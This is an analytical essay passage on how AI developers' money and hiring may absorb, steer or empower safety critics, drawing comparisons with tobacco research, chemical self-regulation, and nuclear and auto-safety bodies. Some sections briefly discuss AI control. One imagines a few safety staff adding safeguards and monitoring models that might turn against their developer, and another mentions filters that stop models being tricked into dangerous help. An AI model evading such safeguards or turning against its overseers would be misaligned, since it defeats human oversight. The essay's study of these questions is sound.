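Elmore's best-known example is Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grantmaker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He had written that the technology such companies were building had a significant chance of destroying humanity's future, according to *The moral critic of the AI industry*. Elmore called him a "sellout". She told Shapira that he listed the reasons against joining in a long public explanation, then joined anyway. She also believes his arrival reassured other employees who had doubts, though she is judging the company from outside.

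In *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, Abraham Rowe (2026) describes feeling the pull of jobs at AI developers without having taken one. He was leaving his job to start a small charity, which he and others had judged to be his best chance of doing good. Other effective altruists still constantly and subtly signaled that he was making a mistake. The alternatives lost their appeal when he imagined them without the higher pay or the closeness to power. People can therefore come to depend on a developer's money before they receive any of it.

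Contracts can also make it harder to leave. *Several promising software engineers have asked me*, an essay that advises against joining a leading AI company, warns that employees who make an important discovery about alignment may be under a binding agreement not to take it elsewhere.

If the main effect of developers' money is to absorb people, individual critics should become quieter after a developer hires them, and some should speak up again after they leave.

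### Steering topics

Funders can steer research as they steer movements, by choosing whose work to support. In *Experimentation by industrial selection*, Holman and Bruner used medical history and a formal model to show how industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual scientist. For this to happen, researchers must use different methods and the profession must reward merit. A company finds researchers whose methods already tend to favour it and funds them, so they produce more work and the profession rewards them for it.

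Imagine 100 equally productive researchers. Half study how to release models safely, and half study whether companies should build some models at all. A company hires an assistant for everyone in the release group, which doubles that group's output and raises its share of papers to two-thirds. If universities fill new posts in proportion to papers published, two-thirds of the new staff will come from the release group, without anyone having changed their mind or falsified a result. Those staff will train the next generation of students.

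Publicity can strengthen the effect. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that additional favourable results give an industry more to share selectively with policymakers and the public.

The tobacco industry steered research much more crudely. Its Council for Tobacco Research announced in 1986 that it had spent over $130 million on independent research, which had produced nearly 2,600 papers. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects. The people choosing projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged that smoking was dangerous. They also looked for other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that the industry also promoted research on asbestos. Asbestos does cause lung cancer, so this research was valuable, but it also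 helped the industry by drawing attention away from tobacco.

The comparison is imperfect because tobacco companies denied that their product was dangerous, while some AI developers say openly that theirs could be. Any steering by AI developers would therefore probably favour research on how to continue development safely over research on whether to continue. The Abdallas also concede that they can't prove what technology companies intend. Lawsuits forced tobacco companies to release internal documents, but nothing comparable had happened to technology companies when the Abdallas wrote.

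"The Grey Hoodie Project" examined the funding of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, using a list of large technology companies that included OpenAI. Of the 33 professors who had published on AI ethics and whose funding could be traced, 19 (58%) had received a grant or award from one of these companies. Including past jobs and support during graduate study raised the figure to 32 of the 33. The paper could not trace the funding of many others.

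The companies seem to have funded AI research generally rather than targeting the ethicists. Among all AI professors with traceable funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received grants or awards, the same share as among the ethicists. This is enough to create dependence, but it is weak evidence of whether the money changed anyone's choice of topic. Studies of sponsorship bias, the tendency of research to favor its funder, are a better test of that.

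### Borrowing a reputation

A developer that funds a critic can gain from the critic's good name even if the critic's research and opinions stay the same. In a 1990 trial in Mississippi over harm from cigarettes, jurors saw a list of all the universities and medical schools that the tobacco council had supported. The list made the industry look responsible, whatever the researchers had found.

The Abdallas see a parallel in the Partnership on AI, which Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Amazon and others founded in 2016 to develop good practice. Some nonprofit participants concluded that they had no power in it and mainly gave it legitimacy. The human rights group Access Now left, saying it had not found that the partnership changed member companies' attitudes.

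Whittaker argues that companies "co-opt and neutralize critique" partly by funding and promoting their weakest critics, who treat the spread of AI as inevitable and discuss how to govern it. Elmore similarly argues that a safety test that finds something alarming can be worse than useless if nobody acts on the result, because it suggests that somebody has the problem under control.

Academics' names can also make a political position seem more credible. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) criticises a proposal for science-based AI policy because five of its 17 authors had industry affiliations that the proposal did not disclose. The critics saw this as a warning sign about calls for more evidence before strict regulation.

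Hiring critics and borrowing their reputations can work against each other. Holdo and Bengtsson's reasoning implies that a company that wants to impress legislators should leave its critics independent. Hiring someone whom worried engineers admire is more useful for recruiting them. Researchers looking for evidence of borrowed reputation should therefore examine what developers tell each audience. If developers rarely tell legislators, customers or job applicants about the safety work they fund, they are probably not paying for reputation.

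### Safety work that sells

Some safety research makes products better. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that methods for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn those models into products, and that research on dangerous capabilities can inspire colleagues to build them. By this argument, researchers may speed up the development they fear even if they never soften their criticism.

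*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models developers' commercial reasons to invest in safety. Businesses that use an AI model bear costs when it behaves unsafely, so a developer that invests in safety can charge them higher fees. Competition between those businesses generally increases the investment. The businesses benefit, but neither they nor the developer have the same reason to spend money on preventing harm to other people unless fines or lawsuits make them pay for it.

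If developers fund safety research mainly to get useful engineering, we should expect them to pay generously for reliability and protection against common misuse, even when no critic is watching. We should also expect them to spend much less on research that would most likely lead them not to sell a product. This need not involve co-optation.

### Funding what one believes in

Donors normally support work they believe in, and nobody calls an animal charity captured because animal lovers fund it. One commenter on Rowe's essay suggested that people may simply disagree with him about what does the most good. An Anthropic employee who thinks a pause would benefit less careful companies has an honest reason to fund safety tests but not PauseAI.

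Proponents of the absorption argument answer that a donor's sincerity doesn't help a recipient that depends too heavily on the donor's money to publish an unwelcome result. This answer is strong for organisations that judge the company, because an outside evaluator, unlike an animal charity, may have to decide whether its donors' business is dangerous. It is weaker for a group that works on alignment theory and may never produce a finding that threatens a developer.

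The answer doesn't show that owning shares shaped the donors' beliefs, either. To show that, we would need to know what the same people funded before they owned shares, or what similar people without shares fund now. Grant records could also show whether groups such as PauseAI get less funding.

### Whether the job changes people

Another objection is that companies hire people who already agree with them. Ben West, replying to Rowe, said he knew of few convincing examples of AI money corrupting safety advocates. The people he knew who now worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, seemed to have been comfortable with it all along. One had discovered during a safety fellowship that they did not share the other participants' fear of human extinction.

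Another commenter replied that thoughtful people whose judgement had slipped would still have thoughtful reasons, so West was asking for evidence that might never appear. That is a fair warning, but it also means that a good explanation for joining a company can't be evidence of corruption. West said that people who regretted working on more powerful models usually told him they had known they disagreed with the leadership but stayed because they thought leaving would be worse, so their beliefs had not changed.

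Readers of Elmore's post *Selling out to AI companies is bad* disagreed about how serious the danger is. One thought that people underestimate how much money and prestige affect their judgement, and overestimate their own influence on others. This reader suggested that anyone who does join an AI company should live well below their salary, keep friends outside the company and announce in advance what would make them leave. Another reader called Elmore's advice overstated and probably harmful. *Should you work at a frontier AI company* disagrees with her and ranks some roles at these companies among the most valuable jobs available.

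Holman and Bruner's model supports a different reply, because the company in it succeeds without changing anyone. But that reply supports only the claim that money steers topics. Hiring a recruit who never wanted a halt doesn't reduce the number of people demanding one.

### From hiring to silence

Elmore mocks what she calls the "Anthropic defense", in which employees say things would go worse without them. She objects that they can imagine whatever alternative suits them. Her side's argument also depends on an imagined alternative. A researcher Anthropic did not hire might have joined PauseAI, but might also have gone to another developer, a university or an ordinary software company.

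The argument also depends on nobody replacing the people developers recruit. Elmore herself describes growing support from outside the field. She hears daily of people who join after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, and she puts public support for her platform at 60 to 80%, depending on the question. If she is right, campaigners may have gained more supporters than developers have hired away.

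It is easier to defend the narrower conclusion that the demand for a halt has lost some of the technical experts who could have argued for it. Public support can't fully replace them. A legislator who wants an expert opinion on a new model may find that nearly everyone who has examined it closely works for its developer or needs the developer's permission to examine the next one.

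## The case that funded insiders restrain developers

Many people who take jobs at AI developers agree with the critics about the danger. Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher whom Elmore called a sellout, puts the risk to humanity's future at 10% or more and thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk on everyone. He also supports stopping all developers from building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until somebody knows much better how to do it safely. He joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character because he thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, though he wasn't sure he was right.

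Holden Karnofsky led the revision of Anthropic's safety framework. In an 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said the world would probably pause AI development if everyone thought as he did. He works at a developer because he thinks a company with leading models can reduce the danger in ways nobody else can. He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and says he is not a neutral party. He also tells listeners they needn't trust any AI company.

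So people can hold this position while distrusting the companies. They do have to explain how a worried employee changes what a company does.

### Seeing the evidence

A developer's staff can see much more than outsiders of how a model behaves during training, in internal tests and when customers use it. Karnofsky worries that an AI could cause a disaster that nobody ever traces to it. Many customers use models on terms that require the developer to delete every exchange. If an AI did serious damage with a customer's passwords, investigators might blame the customer and miss the warning about AI. He wants people to work out compromises, such as keeping records for a limited time in secure storage. An outsider could propose the same thing, but staff can more easily learn which records the company deletes and what its customers would accept.

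Staff can also tell the public what they think. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). A legislator may take these statements more seriously from him than from a campaigner.

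In July, 1,324 employees of leading developers asked the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The programmer Simon Willison noted that the signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Because a chief executive signed it, the statement is weak evidence that staff restrain their bosses, though it may still help people who want laws.

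### Ten people in a careless company

In *Ten people on the inside* (2025), Buck Shlegeris of the nonprofit Redwood Research asks what safety staff could do at a company that doesn't much care about safety. He imagines a developer in a hurry, where ten employees take seriously the risk that its models will turn against it, while their colleagues mostly profess concern without acting on it.

The ten have little influence, but the company lets people start projects without much permission. They can gather evidence of danger, add safeguards and do alignment research, as long as tolerating them is easier than firing them. Their safeguards have to take few resources and not make anyone else's work harder, or colleagues will remove them. Shlegeris thinks ten such people could still reduce the risk substantially. Researchers elsewhere can help by designing safeguards that a small team can run by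 itself.

Readers of the essay doubted that the ten would get this far. Shlegeris sometimes imagines them with 3% of the company's computing power. One reader started from 1%, because the team would be ten of about 1,000 research staff, then cut the figure to 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other research. Even Anthropic reported giving safety work only 6%, so 3% seems high for a company that doesn't care much about safety.

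The same reader thought that almost every useful safeguard affects someone else's work. One possible exception was checking records of what AI systems had already done inside the company. Another reader pointed out that management might keep the ten away from the riskiest projects or stop hiring people like them.

Even if the ten succeed, they may constrain the company only slightly, because they get their safeguards by avoiding confrontation over what the company most wants to do.

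### Making precautions easy to copy

Karnofsky's favourite way for insiders to have influence is to make precautions more practical. Staff at a developer build a precaution that is too burdensome at first, then refine it until the company can use it without falling behind competitors. Other companies can then adopt it, and look bad if they don't.

His example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving dangerous help, such as instructions for making biological weapons. He told 80,000 Hours that the filters took a good deal of effort to get working and more to make practical. An academic team could have published a prototype, but it couldn't have built the filters into Claude or dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked.

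Governments can copy precautions too. Karnofsky has found in policy discussions that officials care a lot about whether a rule would slow the industry. They are therefore more willing to require precautions that developers already take.

It is hard to tell how much of this copying is about safety. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model towards answers that people prefer, has spread throughout the industry. But it also makes chatbots much better products, and Karnofsky acknowledges that some people therefore consider it a commercial invention. Filters that annoy paying customers are a better test, since a company that only wants sales has less reason to copy them.

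### Leaving and holding the company to its word

Safety staff also have influence because their departure can hurt the developer. Fortune (2026) reported that when Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Selznick thought an organisation would respond to this kind of power. Managers who expect such an exit may give way beforehand, and then no one outside hears of the dispute.

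But the threat works only if managers believe it. Someone who thinks ten worried employees are much better than none has a reason to stay after every argument they lose. Shlegeris usually advises safety staff against leaving companies that have very few of them. That may be good advice for each person, but a company has less to fear if it knows they will follow it. Carlsmith has tried to avoid this problem by arranging his finances so that he can afford to quit. He has also said in advance that if he couldn't write publicly as he wished, he would consider that a strong reason to leave.

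Published commitments are supposed to make a company answerable even when nobody resigns. Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023, hoped that companies would work hard to avoid the embarrassment of missing a standard they had published. He says Anthropic staff who consider weakening a safeguard often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next public report. Outside critics can also quote the standard.

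A company can rewrite its own safety policy, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it gave up the implied promise to pause alone if its safeguards fell short. Oliver Habryka, a longtime critic of the policy, objected that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at will. Karnofsky answered that the revision had taken him a year of hard work. If so, the commitment was somewhat hard to change from inside the company, but outsiders who had relied on it could object but not prevent the change.

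### Measures that do not slow a company

Karnofsky had pushed for the change because he thinks strict promises work badly. He doesn't believe that any leading developer will pause or slow down much on its own because of a policy like this. He would rather get as much safety as possible for a given amount of what he calls "business pain". Wiblin, who interviewed him, summarised the hope as very large benefits for very little "safety tax", meaning the extra burden of precautions.

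He also thinks that harsh rules discourage honesty. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had passed certain levels of ability would have forced Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that this gave the company an incentive not to declare them. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to find that models hadn't reached those levels, although he doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

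A weak precaution that every developer adopts can reduce total risk more than a strong one that only one developer adopts. As a hypothetical example, suppose five developers each cause a fifth of the total risk. If one adopts a drastic precaution that removes 90% of its own share, and nobody copies it, total risk falls by 18%. If all its customers then move to the other four, whose risk grows in proportion, the benefit disappears. If all five instead adopt a cheap precaution that removes only 30% of each company's share, total risk falls by 30%.

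The arithmetic supports Karnofsky's argument as long as a partial reduction is worth having, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks the remaining 70% will probably kill everyone.

Critics read his claim as a concession. If developers adopt only precautions that don't slow them down, their safety staff will never persuade them to stop, which is what critics most want. A precaution that barely burdens a company is also a weak constraint at best. Carlsmith shares some of this doubt, and is wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing the right thing at a heavy commercial cost. Karnofsky doesn't think voluntary policies can keep the risk low, and agrees that the world can't leave the matter to the companies. One reader was dismayed to find this in a single sentence two-thirds of the way through Karnofsky's long defence of the new policy.

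The two sides therefore agree on much of what companies will do on their own, but disagree about how people worried about AI should spend their time. Karnofsky expects governments to gradually require more of what developers already do. Habryka thinks the effort that went into company policies should have gone into persuading legislators that AI is already advancing too fast. Habryka's side has the better argument if the necessary law would require something no developer would do voluntarily, because insiders can't provide a working example of it.

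Karnofsky's favourite precedent also gives outside critics a role. Animal welfare campaigners asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. The change was cheap for the companies and mattered to the hens. When a company refused, ten protesters might turn up, and it often gave in to avoid bad publicity. Those protesters didn't work for the grocers. If AI developers hire most of the people who could apply similar pressure, cheap precautions may also be harder to win.

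### Who would do it otherwise

Defenders of insiders also say that the industry would carry on without them. Karnofsky thinks some developers would be delighted if Anthropic stopped, because they would have a better chance of winning. He rejects the idea that all developers want to slow down and are only waiting for the others. On this view, if a careful company leaves the race, the remaining developers are less careful on average, and AI development may not be delayed by much.

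Coxon described this as the theory that keeps Anthropic's staff "locked in a race to get there first". Any developer can use it, including one that is mistaken about its own virtue. One of Karnofsky's readers added that caution isn't a permanent trait. A company is no longer the cautious one if it moves as fast as a reckless rival to keep up.

Carlsmith prefers the present industry to one without Anthropic. But he warns that the comparison is easy to get wrong, because we also have to imagine what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

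If an equally able and equally worried person would otherwise fill a job at an AI company, taking it does little extra harm but also adds little restraint. The replacement argument for taking the job is strongest when the likely alternative hire would be just as useful to the company but much less careful. That seems more plausible for a senior post with a say over releases than for one of many research jobs that safety-minded graduates compete for.

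The choice of company also matters. Shlegeris does not apply his argument for staying to Anthropic, because it already has many people who would try to add sensible safeguards. One more makes less difference there than at a company with ten such people, though Anthropic may still be a good place to do research that others can use. Carlsmith accepts that he is adding to the concentration of safety researchers at Anthropic, but thinks his particular work justifies it.

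### What safety staff do for the company

An employee who restrains a developer may also strengthen it. Karnofsky partly counts on this, hoping that a responsible company will attract better recruits and that its rivals will have to behave more responsibly to compete for them. But some of those recruits build more powerful models instead of working on safety, and a good reputation can also bring in investors and customers.

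Carlsmith agrees that anyone who joins an organisation should expect, as a first approximation, to help it do more of what it already does. A safety researcher can be an exception if their own work offsets this enough. To know whether it does, we would have to compare how much safer the researcher makes the models with how much sooner the company builds dangerous ones with their help, and nobody has measured either.

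Where the recruits come from may partly answer this reply. Karnofsky expects that if Anthropic paused alone, its rivals would probably find it easier to hire people and raise money. This suggests that much of the talent and money Anthropic's reputation attracts would otherwise go to another developer. If so, its safety staff mainly shift those resources from one company to another. The reply is more damaging if the reputation brings in people who would otherwise have stayed out of the industry. Carlsmith, for example, came from outside it.

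### Shares in the company

Developers usually pay staff partly in shares. When Carlsmith announced his move, one critic asked why he was comfortable accepting shares. The critic argued that people who judge whether a model is safe should make sure they won't lose a fortune if they decide it isn't.

Suppose an evaluator owns $5 million in shares and reports a danger that delays a release. If the delay lowers the share price by 10%, the evaluator loses $500,000. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares yet, so they couldn't avoid this conflict of interest by selling all their shares first.

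Carlsmith called the conflict real and said that refusing shares would remove much of it. He decided to accept them for now and perhaps give them up later. He wanted money to donate, but acknowledged that he also cared about his own security and freedom, and about helping his family. He noted that a salary can distort judgement too, because people don't want to lose it by making trouble.

Carlsmith's reply on recruitment depends on how the company would pay people if not in shares. A developer could pay all its staff in cash, or pay only safety staff in cash and keep their total pay level with their colleagues'. If it does neither, safety staff who refuse shares must take a large pay cut. He fears that expecting this of them would push researchers who care about both safety and money towards making models more powerful. This is a good objection to the pay cut, but not to equal pay in cash.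 Equal pay might be difficult to arrange when nobody knows what the shares will be worth, but a company could at least offer it to the few people who sign off its risk assessments.

Another Anthropic employee thought the shares hardly mattered. He had made a binding pledge to give half of his to charity, and said he had never noticed their value affecting him when he argued for something that would cost the company money. He considered his friends, colleagues and secure, high-status job much stronger sources of bias. A reader replied that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee also pointed out that his colleagues would give far larger sums to causes he cared about, so he would want Anthropic to prosper even if he owned no shares. If he is right, taking shares away from individual evaluators would remove only part of the conflict of interest.

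Owning shares might help someone argue for caution inside the company, where colleagues can see that the speaker would lose money too. But outsiders can't easily tell what is in a company's interest, and many already suspect that talk of extinction is advertising, so they have more reason to believe a safety judgement from someone who owns no shares.

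## The case that the terms of the funding decide the outcome

On a third view, whether a company's money silences critics or restrains the company depends on the terms that come with it: who chooses the topics, who can end the funding, who controls publication, and whether anyone can impose a penalty after a bad finding. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that AI evaluators need more than financial independence. He also wants to know whether an auditor will lose business after an unfavourable report.

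AI safety is too young a field to settle whether the terms of the funding decide the outcome. But other industries have paid for research into their own dangers, or for their own oversight, for much longer and under very different terms.

### The tobacco companies' research council

American cigarette companies founded the Tobacco Industry Research Committee in 1954 and later renamed it the Council for Tobacco Research. They said it would pay independent scientists to find out whether smoking caused lung cancer. Internal documents later showed that the companies had created it for public relations, according to Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research*.

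The council had a scientific advisory board of well-regarded researchers who reviewed proposals, but some projects, known as "special projects", never went to the board. From 1966 the companies' lawyers made many of the funding decisions themselves. They also helped to design the studies and publicise the results. The council spent at least $14.6 million on special projects between 1972 and 1991. In 1978 the chief lawyer at Brown & Williamson, one of the companies, wrote that these projects were partly a way to find scientists who could testify for the industry. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995) concluded from company documents that scientific merit had played little role in the choice of projects.

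A sister body, the Center for Indoor Air Research, allows a closer comparison because it used the same companies' money to fund projects chosen in two ways. From 1989 to 1993 it awarded $11.2 million to projects reviewed by a panel of scientists and $4.0 million to projects reviewed by a board of tobacco executives. Of the projects the scientists reviewed, 70% examined pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Almost two-thirds of those the executives reviewed dealt with second-hand smoke, and most of these measured how much of it people breathed in rather than whether it made them ill. The industry often argued that people breathed in too little to be harmed, and it presented some of this work at government hearings.

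So it mattered who chose the projects, even though the funder was the same. The projects the scientists chose may still have served the companies. Bero thinks they gave the centre credibility and drew attention to other pollutants. In 1992 the centre also removed tobacco smoke from its stated mission, and even an honest panel can do little about a question that the funder has placed outside its remit.

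The companies controlled publication too. Philip Morris bought a German laboratory in 1970, and its executives in the United States decided which results to release. They withheld evidence that the smoke drifting from a lit cigarette is more toxic than the smoke the smoker inhales.

Dr Seltzer, a scientist the council had funded, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that the council supported "all kinds of research", including work against the companies' interests. That may well be true of the projects the advisory board approved, but it is a weak defence of the council as a whole, because the lawyers could send the most sensitive questions elsewhere.

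A 1998 legal settlement with American states dissolved both bodies. Two years later Philip Morris set up a research programme with a similar structure, and three of its six advisers had previous ties to the indoor air centre. In 2006 a court barred the American companies from recreating the old bodies in form or function, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

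### Responsible Care

The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme set rules for companies and did not fund research, so it resembles AI developers' safety frameworks more than their grants. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade body, started it in 1989. A leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984, and the share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% to 14% over the decade.

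Every member of the association had to adopt the programme, with its six codes and more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to take certain steps but set no targets for results. For example, a company needed a programme to reduce waste but decided how much to reduce, so it could have met the requirement by using less office paper. Members graded their own progress each year and sent the results to the association. One of the association's board members called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company but had never done so for breaking the codes.

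Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already identified collective action problems in the programme. Each company benefits from the industry's good name whether or not it does its share of the work. But the programme might still have worked by embarrassing chief executives in front of their peers, creating new habits, or spreading advice from better-run companies.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared the programme's members with non-members, using the emissions that factories must report to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The data covered 3,606 chemical plants and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. The sample included 130 members in 1990 and 160 by 1996.

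Raw tonnage would have been misleading, so they weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity. A pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a plant of a given size in a given line of business would normally emit that year:

relative emissions = actual emissions − expected emissions

A plant with a positive score was dirtier than similar plants. King and Lenox averaged the scores of each company's plants, giving larger plants more weight, and counted a fall in that average from one year to the next as an improvement.

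Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than others in the same business, and after joining they improved more slowly than non-members. Emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, but after 1990 the decline sped up mainly among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned public attention towards those companies.

The finding that members improved more slowly is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies. The estimate with those controls relied on the few companies that joined or left during the study. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully at the start, which would have made them look dirtier. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not made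 members improve faster.

The programme did bring its members one benefit. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that an accident at one chemical company did less damage to the others after Responsible Care began. If members got this protection without cutting their pollution any faster, they gained a reputation by doing less than the public might have supposed.

But the programme partly succeeded. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, studied 2,963 plants and estimated that participation cut accidents by 69%, or about three a year for every 100 plants. A different statistical method gave a much smaller reduction, of 0.66 accidents. Perhaps self-regulation works better on explosions than on emissions because explosions wreck the company's own plant, while emissions mostly harm the neighbours.

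The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reported that the industry said it had replaced the old codes with a modernised management system. From 2005 members also had to obtain third-party certification. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) found no significant effect on accidents. These results should discourage anyone who expects outside audits to fix AI developers' voluntary policies.

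### An institute with two paymasters

The EPA and the motor industry founded the Health Effects Institute in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions. Each normally provides about half of the institute's core budget. The EPA contributed $25 million for 2015 to 2020, according to its *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2018).

The Health Effects Institute's two sponsors have to agree on its board, but they have little other control over the research. The board appoints a research committee without asking the sponsors, and that committee picks projects by open competition. A separate committee reviews the results, and the institute publishes all of them, favourable or not, with the reviewers' commentary.

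Its best-known test came from two studies linking fine particles in the air to early death, the Harvard Six Cities Study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society. They had helped justify the strict limits the EPA set in 1997. Industry groups disputed the findings and wanted someone independent to check the data. The institute gave the job to a team led by the statistician Daniel Krewski.

The Health Effects Institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study* (2000) largely confirmed the original results. The reanalysis team compared a sample of the original records with the data the researchers had used and found few errors. It then reran the analysis with different statistical models and added factors such as climate and other pollutants. It also found that pollution seemed to have less effect on people with more education, and that sulphur dioxide had its own association with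 mortality.

Carmakers had therefore helped to pay for a body that upheld evidence for rules that would burden their industry. The rules were already three years old, but the reanalysis removed one of the main arguments against them. The EPA also had a stake in the result, since a failed replication would have embarrassed it. The institute's arrangement may work partly because its sponsors want different answers, so each has a reason to object if the other interferes.

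Research with this kind of independence can be slow. In 1986, the institute had completed four projects and had 49 under way, according to *Air Quality Standards*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO. An AI developer could release several generations of models in six years.

### Nuclear operators and their regulator

American electricity companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979. It should have failed by the usual tests of independence, because the companies pay for it themselves and it keeps its inspection reports on their plants confidential.

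Joseph Rees, who studied the nuclear industry's institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged it highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. The book's title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could end the whole industry. When embarrassing a company failed, the institute could also turn to the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that the institute twice showed the commission its assessment of a plant, and that the commission then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

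There were also fewer nuclear operators than chemical companies, and regulation limited the competition between them. An operator that paused for repairs was unlikely to lose customers to a faster rival, whereas an AI developer that paused might. Every operator also belonged to the institute, so nobody could compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did for chemicals.

### Insurers that crash cars

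The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety gets its money from American car insurers, who pay out less when crashes injure fewer people. It crashes new cars and publishes safety ratings. In 2012 it introduced a harsher test, in which the front corner of the car hits a barrier. Most of the luxury cars it tested first did badly, and manufacturers later changed their designs.

The institute can't fine a carmaker or take a model off the road, but buyers can choose another car. Its funders lose nothing when a car does badly, and they gain if the manufacturer fixes it.

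AI has no close equivalent yet. Insurers that cover businesses against harm done by AI models could pay for tests in the same way. They would have good reason to care about common accidents, but less to care about a catastrophe so large that no insurer could pay the claims.

### What separates the five

| Body | Payer | Topic control | Publication rights | Sanction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
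| Council for Tobacco Research | Cigarette companies | Scientific board for some projects, company lawyers for others | Lawyers helped to decide how to use results | None | Helped the companies to dispute the harm of smoking |
| Responsible Care | Chemical companies | Trade association wrote the codes, members set their own targets | Members reported on themselves to the association | Expulsion, which it had not used by 2000 | Emissions fell no faster among members, accidents probably fell |
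| Health Effects Institute | EPA and motor industry, about half each | Expert committee that sponsors do not approve | Institute publishes all results | None of its own, but the EPA can base rules on its findings | Largely confirmed studies that industry disputed |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Nuclear operators | Institute inspects plants to its own standards | Institute keeps reports confidential | Can pass its findings to a regulator that can close plants | Lower risk of accidents, in Rees's judgement |
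| Insurance Institute for Highway Safety | Car insurers | Institute designs its own tests | Institute publishes all ratings | Lost sales for carmakers | Manufacturers redesigned cars |

The source of the money only partly explains the outcome. Nuclear operators and chemical companies both paid for all of their own oversight, but if Rees is right, it worked much better in the nuclear industry. Openness doesn't fully explain the difference either, because the nuclear institute kept its reports secret.

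The possibility of a penalty explains the outcomes better. The nuclear regulator could close a plant, the EPA could write a rule, and car buyers could choose another car. Nobody outside the industry was ready to act on the tobacco council's findings or on a chemical company's poor marks under Responsible Care. King reached a similar view of self-regulation in general. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he wrote that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that they also tend to have impartial checks.

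Publishing findings seems to matter most where no regulator can use them. The car insurers' institute, for example, would achieve very little if it sent its ratings only to manufacturers. Control over topics matters most in research, where a funder can avoid unwelcome findings by not funding the studies that might produce them.

The power to end the funding is harder to judge. The tobacco companies could have closed their council whenever it stopped being useful to them. Either sponsor of the Health Effects Institute could badly damage it by leaving, but the other would remain and would probably ask why.

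Five cases can't establish any of this firmly. They are well known largely because of how they turned out, and a different five might suggest another pattern. They also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. The nuclear institute had a powerful regulator behind it, few members and little competition between them, and any of these might explain its record.

They also do not show that good terms cause good results. Cigarette companies that wanted to keep a controversy alive would never have accepted the Health Effects Institute's rules. Nuclear operators accepted inspections after an accident frightened them. Companies may agree to strict terms only when they already fear something worse. If so, that fear leads them to accept the terms and explains most of the good results. This is the most serious problem for the third position, because better terms would then be available mainly to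 people who already have some power over the industry.

None of the five had to decide whether its industry should continue. The nuclear institute existed to keep nuclear power going. At their best, these arrangements made an industry safer, which is a real constraint but not the halt that some critics of AI developers want.

### Proposals for AI

In September 2026 President Trump presented a one-page accord that encouraged AI companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. It is voluntary, although Trump called it "morally binding", and in that respect it looks much like Responsible Care.

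Anthropic says there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that the money should eventually come from "pooled or government sources", CNBC reported. For now it pays Accenture directly. The developers' AI Safety Fund is already pooled, but it is voluntary and their own industry association runs it. A compulsory levy would be stronger, because every developer would pay according to its size and a separate body would spend the money without asking them.

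Even a small levy could raise a lot by the field's standards. A 1% levy on Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure would have raised about $90 million in the first half of 2026. METR said in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million over six months.

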